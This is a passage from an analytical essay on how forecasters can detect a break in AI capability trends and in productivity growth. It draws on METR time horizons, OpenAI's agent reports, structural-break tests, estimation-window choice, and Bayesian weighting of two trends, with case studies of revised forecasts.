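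Like METR's earlier finding that agents score lower when people judge their work, these results show how capable models are, but not how fast they are improving. A model that designs no useful evaluations this year may have come much closer than last year's model, but a count of useful evaluations would be zero for both.

### What OpenAI's agents do at work

AI companies' own research is a harder test than METR's tasks because researchers give agents whatever work they have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that before June, AI agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day.

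These figures measure input. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power to run them. It warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as such figures. It expects the work that agents do worst to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did.

Success rates are closer to an outcome. In September OpenAI reported that the rates had generally risen from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but that a person had needed to step in on over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, adds figures by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help.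 They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

A model's success can depend more on the kind of task than on its length. METR found that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon is therefore an average over a particular mix of tasks, and two organisations with different mixes will get different time horizons for the same model.

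### Naam's case against the charts

The writer Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares how long the tasks are that models complete with 80% probability. The table shows how many times longer the estimates based on benchmarks are than the estimates based on the companies' own tasks. *AI 2027* is a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress.

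| Estimate at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's tasks | Compared with Google's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, converted from ECI | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Best model on 1 September, converted from ECI | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row starts from an estimate of 26.7 hours, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks and 9 for Google's. The gap is also partly due to a difference in models, because the row compares the best model available with whatever the companies' researchers were using. Naam matches the models in the first row, which cuts the gap to about a quarter of its size.

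Naam gets even the matched figures by converting models' ECI scores into time horizons, not from METR measurements, so any error in the conversion becomes part of the gap. The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. If the best models have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, and the odds of success fall at the rate in the earlier worked example (b = 1), their 80% time horizon is about 15 hours, or less if the odds fall more slowly.

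The choice of 80% also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which suggests that their 50% time horizon is very roughly two hours. METR's working week is about 20 times as long, which is still a large gap but much smaller than a factor of 133.

Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that ECI may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks are impossible. The third could matter a lot for 80% time horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured 80% time horizon drops to 9 minutes, while its 50% time horizon falls only to 50 minutes. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model can't do better than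 80%.

Outsiders cannot settle the objection about Anthropic. Naam complains, fairly, that the company has not published comparable data and made METR redact the best evidence for its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

METR also measures task length differently. It times people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. If an OpenAI researcher who knows the code would need a third of the time, the two measures would differ threefold even if the agent did equally well on both sets of tasks.

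Naam is still right that a week-long time horizon doesn't mean an AI model can do a week of a researcher's work, and METR has said much the same. But a gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real tasks is not evidence against a faster trend. If time horizons on real tasks also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months.

Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important for a forecaster. He finds that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations imply. At METR's rate, it should have slightly more than doubled in those four months. If it keeps growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply, progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to progress at work.

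However, the tasks probably changed during those months, since OpenAI's September report says that researchers were giving agents longer and more demanding work. Suppose agents improve from 80% to 90% on routine two-hour tasks and from 20% to 40% on difficult ones. If difficult tasks rise from a fifth to half of the total, the overall success rate falls from 68% to 65%, even though the agents improved at both. OpenAI also imposed new security restrictions on its research systems in July and August, which may have held agents back. Four months of such data can't show a stable growth rate, and the data begin too late to test for a break in 2024.

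A better comparison would test successive models on the same sample of past research tasks, using the same rule for success and the time each task actually took a person. OpenAI and Google could do this without waiting for new data.

### One year of American productivity

National productivity is the broadest measure, and it has moved least. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

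Suppose productivity growth normally averages 1.5% a year, about its rate after the internet boom, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Growth of 2.1% is then 0.6 standard deviations above the average. If AI had raised the average to 3%, the rate of the boom years, 2.1% would be 0.9 standard deviations below it. Growth of 2.1% is only 1.25 times as likely under the old average as under the new one, so someone who thought the two averages equally likely should now put the chance of no change at about 56%. If AI had instead raised the average to 2.5%, the same figure would very slightly favour a change.

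AI could also have a real effect in one year that is too small to see, as factory motors did in 1910. If a tenth of the economy became 10% more productive in twelve months, national productivity would rise by an extra one percentage point, which is no more than its ordinary variation. A strong year could also come from a business boom, and a weak one could reflect the long delay before firms reorganise. Statisticians may later revise the figures for either.

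More years of data would help, but slowly. Even if we knew the old average exactly and each year were independent of the last, we would need about four years of data for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, and about eight years for a rise to 2.5%.

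## How soon can a forecaster know, and what should the forecast be until then?

Even a large and lasting change in productivity growth takes years to show up in a break test. Suppose growth averages 1.5% a year for 40 years and then shifts for good to 2.7%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point throughout. If average growth comes out exactly as expected on both sides, the F statistic at the true date is

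F = 1.2² / (1/40 + 1/n)

where n is the number of years since the shift. The threshold for a date found by searching is about 8.7.

| Years since the shift | F | Chance that F passes 8.7 | Productivity above the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 17% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 6.4 | 34% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 9.6 | 56% | 9.9% |
| 13 | 14.1 | 79% | 16.5% |

F reaches the threshold of 8.7 after about seven years, which is also when the usual trimming first leaves the true date in the sample. Someone who had named the date in advance would typically need a little over three years. The delay depends heavily on the size of the shift. If growth had risen only half as much, to 2.1%, F would take about sixty years to reach the threshold.

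Tests designed for the latest data can be faster. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) used one that checks whether the newest forecast errors are unusually large for the series. In simulations based on Canadian output per worker, which grew by about 1.4% a year, the test had at least an even chance of detecting a doubling of growth within about six quarters. When growth rose by half, the chance was only 40 to 50% after five years. Real forecasters would do worse, because the simulations always tested for a change at its true date, which forecasters wouldn't know.

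### Verdicts that changed with the data

van Norden then applied the test to the Canadian figures as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009, to see what a forecaster would have concluded at the time. Strong evidence of a change in early 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a revision of GDP removed all of it. Other evidence appeared in 2006 and was gone within a year.

More often, revisions created new evidence, especially for the 1990s. Some of this was probably spurious too, since growth stalled around 1990 and 1994 but soon resumed. Revisions raised average growth over four years by up to 0.5 percentage points or lowered it by up to 0.8. Forecasters were looking for changes such as a rise from 1.4% to 2.1%, which is only 0.7 points.

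American forecasters were also late. Economists now date the speed-up in productivity growth to the mid-1990s, but a Federal Reserve study that van Norden quotes found that estimates of long-run growth barely moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000. Robert Gordon gave up his scepticism in 2003 and described a second acceleration, about a year before the fast growth ended.

Faster methods can give less stable answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published updates of a model in which the economy switches between high and low trend growth. In September 2006, the model's estimated probability that trend growth had been low in the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for the same quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%.

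### A thirty-year lag

*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, estimates a much longer delay. It uses a model of the American economy in which spending, investment and wages depend partly on how fast people expect productivity to grow, so it can date a change in growth separately from the change in people's beliefs about it. Long-run growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 0.59% to 0.33% a quarter, most likely in 1970 or 1971. Beliefs adjusted in the 2000s. The median estimate is 2003, and the most likely single date is 2008.

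People in the model could reasonably keep believing in the old rate, because strong growth in the 1990s offset the earlier slowdown and they underestimated GDP growth about as often as they overestimated it. A run of errors in one direction appeared only in the early 2000s.

The shift was also small compared with the noise, about 0.3 standard deviations of quarterly growth. If we put the paper's estimates into the F formula with quarterly data starting in 1947, F levels off at about 8, so a forecaster testing TFP alone would typically never reach the threshold, however long the new regime lasted.

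The thirty-year lag describes beliefs inferred from behaviour, and economists knew about the slowdown sooner. Paul David was already trying to explain weak productivity growth in 1990. The evidence for the break is also modest, since allowing for it makes the data only about five times as likely. Adding a second series, on wages, moved the estimated break by about a decade, to the early 1980s. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* attributes this to the narrower group of workers in that series, which is plausible, but the date still depends on the choice of data. The model also treats the 1990s boom as a run of good luck, whereas John Fernald's tests found a break in 1997.

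### Which years should the forecast use?

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much old data to use. Data from before the break bias the forecast, but using only the newest data makes it noisy. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including some old data can improve a forecast even when the break is certain. Old data help most when the break is small, few observations have arrived since, or the series has become noisier.

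Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a formula for the trade-off. In the productivity example, where the standard deviation is 1, the expected squared error of next year's forecast is

1 + (1.2 × share of old years)² + 1/v

where v is the number of years in the estimation window and the share is the fraction of those years that came before the shift. The 1 is next year's own shock, which no forecaster can avoid. The next table leaves it out and shows the avoidable error with 45 years of data.

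| Years used | No shift | Shift five years ago | 20% chance of that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Last 20 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Last 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Last 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of the four forecasts | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The five-year window does best if the shift happened, but only because it happens to start at the right date. Someone who gives the shift a 20% chance does better by averaging the four forecasts. Averaging adds little error if nothing changed and removes more than half of the avoidable error if the shift happened. In a similar calculation with 100 observations, Pesaran and Pick found that averaging raised the expected squared error by only about 1% of the shock variance when there was no break. When the break was as large as a typical shock, averaging usually lowered the error by about a third of that variance.

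A forecaster can also use the data to choose the window, by trying several lengths on recent years and keeping the one that would have predicted best. In the simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a method of this kind did almost as well as using all the data when nothing had changed, and cut the typical error by more than a quarter when something had. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory method exists, and warns that a short window taken from a calm period makes the future look too certain. Forecasters made this mistake before the financial crisis.

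Some real breaks are too small to act on. In *A near optimal test for structural breaks*, Boot and Pick (2017) calculated how large a break must be before a forecaster should discard the older data. If the date of the break is known, discarding the older data improves the forecast when F, computed from the true averages, exceeds 1. If the date is unknown, F may have to be as high as 9, because the forecaster will often cut the data in the wrong place. In a large set of American economic series, the standard search test indicated two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting.

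### Weighing two trends

When the dispute is between two specific trends, a forecaster can give each a probability and update it as data arrive. Suppose the time horizon of the best AI model doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on a proposed new one. Over six months, the old trend predicts 0.86 doublings and the new one 1.5. If measured growth has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the evidence from a measurement x is

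likelihood ratio = exp{[(x − 0.86)² − (x − 1.5)²] / (2 × 0.5²)}

At a reading of 1.5, even a perfect match with the faster trend is only about 2.3 times as likely under that trend as under the old one. A forecaster who began with a 20% probability for the faster trend would move to 36% (odds of 0.25 rise to 0.57). One who began at 4%, roughly the rate per decade of sharp slope changes in older technologies, would reach only 9%.

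A year of data provides much more evidence than six months. Over a year, the old trend predicts growth of 3.3 times and the faster one 8 times. A reading of 8 would favour the faster trend by 27 to 1 and raise its probability from the original 20% to 87%, while a reading of 3.3 would lower it to about 1%. But if the error were a whole doubling, a year would provide only as much evidence as six months did before, and a reading of 8 would again raise the probability to only 36%.

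With a 36% probability on the faster trend, the weighted average of the two forecasts on a log scale is growth of about 4.5 times in the next year. This average minimizes the expected squared error in doublings, but it matches neither trend's forecast, so the forecaster should also give a range. Allowing for the same measurement error, an 80% range runs from about 2.3 to 10 times.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

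Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, but it was unclear whether the trend had really changed, so Cotra chose a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. A four-month doubling time would have implied nearly 50 hours, so on a log scale the median gave the faster trend a weight of roughly 30%.

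In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

That one estimate was weak evidence about the trend. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and only two and a half months had passed since Opus 4.5. Over that time, the seven-month trend implied a rise to 6.4 hours and the four-month trend implied 7.7. By the method above, a reading of 12 hours favours the faster trend by only about 2.3 to 1. The wide interval also suggests a larger error than the assumed 0.5 doublings, which would weaken the evidence further. But Cotra had other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of over eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people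 weeks or months.

METR's November update put recent models at about one working week, or 40 hours, according to Faisal. With a few weeks of the year left, this is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the March figure. It is also about eight times the level of a year earlier, which matches a four-month doubling time. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but Cotra seems to have given too little weight to the faster trend in January, and the March revision was too high.

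### Forecasts halfway between the trends

Benjamin Todd made a similar mistake in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

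Todd's own forecasts were above average but often too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% that September. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend, but the faster one continued.

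These misses don't show that averaging was a bad policy. If the two trends are equally likely, a halfway forecast is reasonable, even though it will be too low if the faster trend continues and too high if it doesn't. Several such forecasts will tend to miss in the same direction because they all depend on whether the faster trend lasts, so their errors together are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. How quickly the forecaster changes the weights matters more. Todd reports making better forecasts after correcting this mistake by the end of 2025.

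Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and models scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median was 62% and the result was 82%. Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

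### False alarms and missed breaks

How sure someone should be before acting depends on the cost of each mistake. Let A be the cost of acting on a break that is not real, M the cost of ignoring one that is, and p the probability that it is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p > A / (A + M)

It makes sense to act once p passes 20% if a missed break is four times as harmful as a false alarm, or 80% if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed break. The 36% probability in the Bayesian example would justify acting in the first case but not in the second. Neither decision depends on whether a break test is significant at the 5% level.

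In the 1990s a false alarm about internet traffic helped persuade telecommunications companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on networks they did not need. Missing a break can also do harm. Central banks use trend productivity to judge how far the economy can grow before inflation rises, so a bank that misses a slowdown may keep interest rates too low. But *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* points out that a slowdown also lowers the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. A bank that misses this effect may set rates too high, so even the direction of the mistake can be hard to predict.

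Some AI forecasters respond to a possible break within days. Five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) brought forward their forecasts of when an AI system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

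Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. If missing a break would leave governments unprepared, an early warning is justified even at a high risk of false alarm. But the update relies on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused, which the public evidence cannot confirm. Urgency justifies publishing an uncertain forecast early, but it does not make the faster trend more likely. If a forecaster raises the probability because missing a break would be worse than a false alarm, readers cannot weigh those harms for themselves.

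Waiting for more data is sometimes worth the delay. In the time-horizon example, six more months of data would probably move a forecaster from 36% to a much more confident view either way. A company planning a data centre that it will use for decades could buy the land now and wait for the next reading before buying the expensive equipment. A government that needs two years to pass a law may have to start while the forecast is still 36%.
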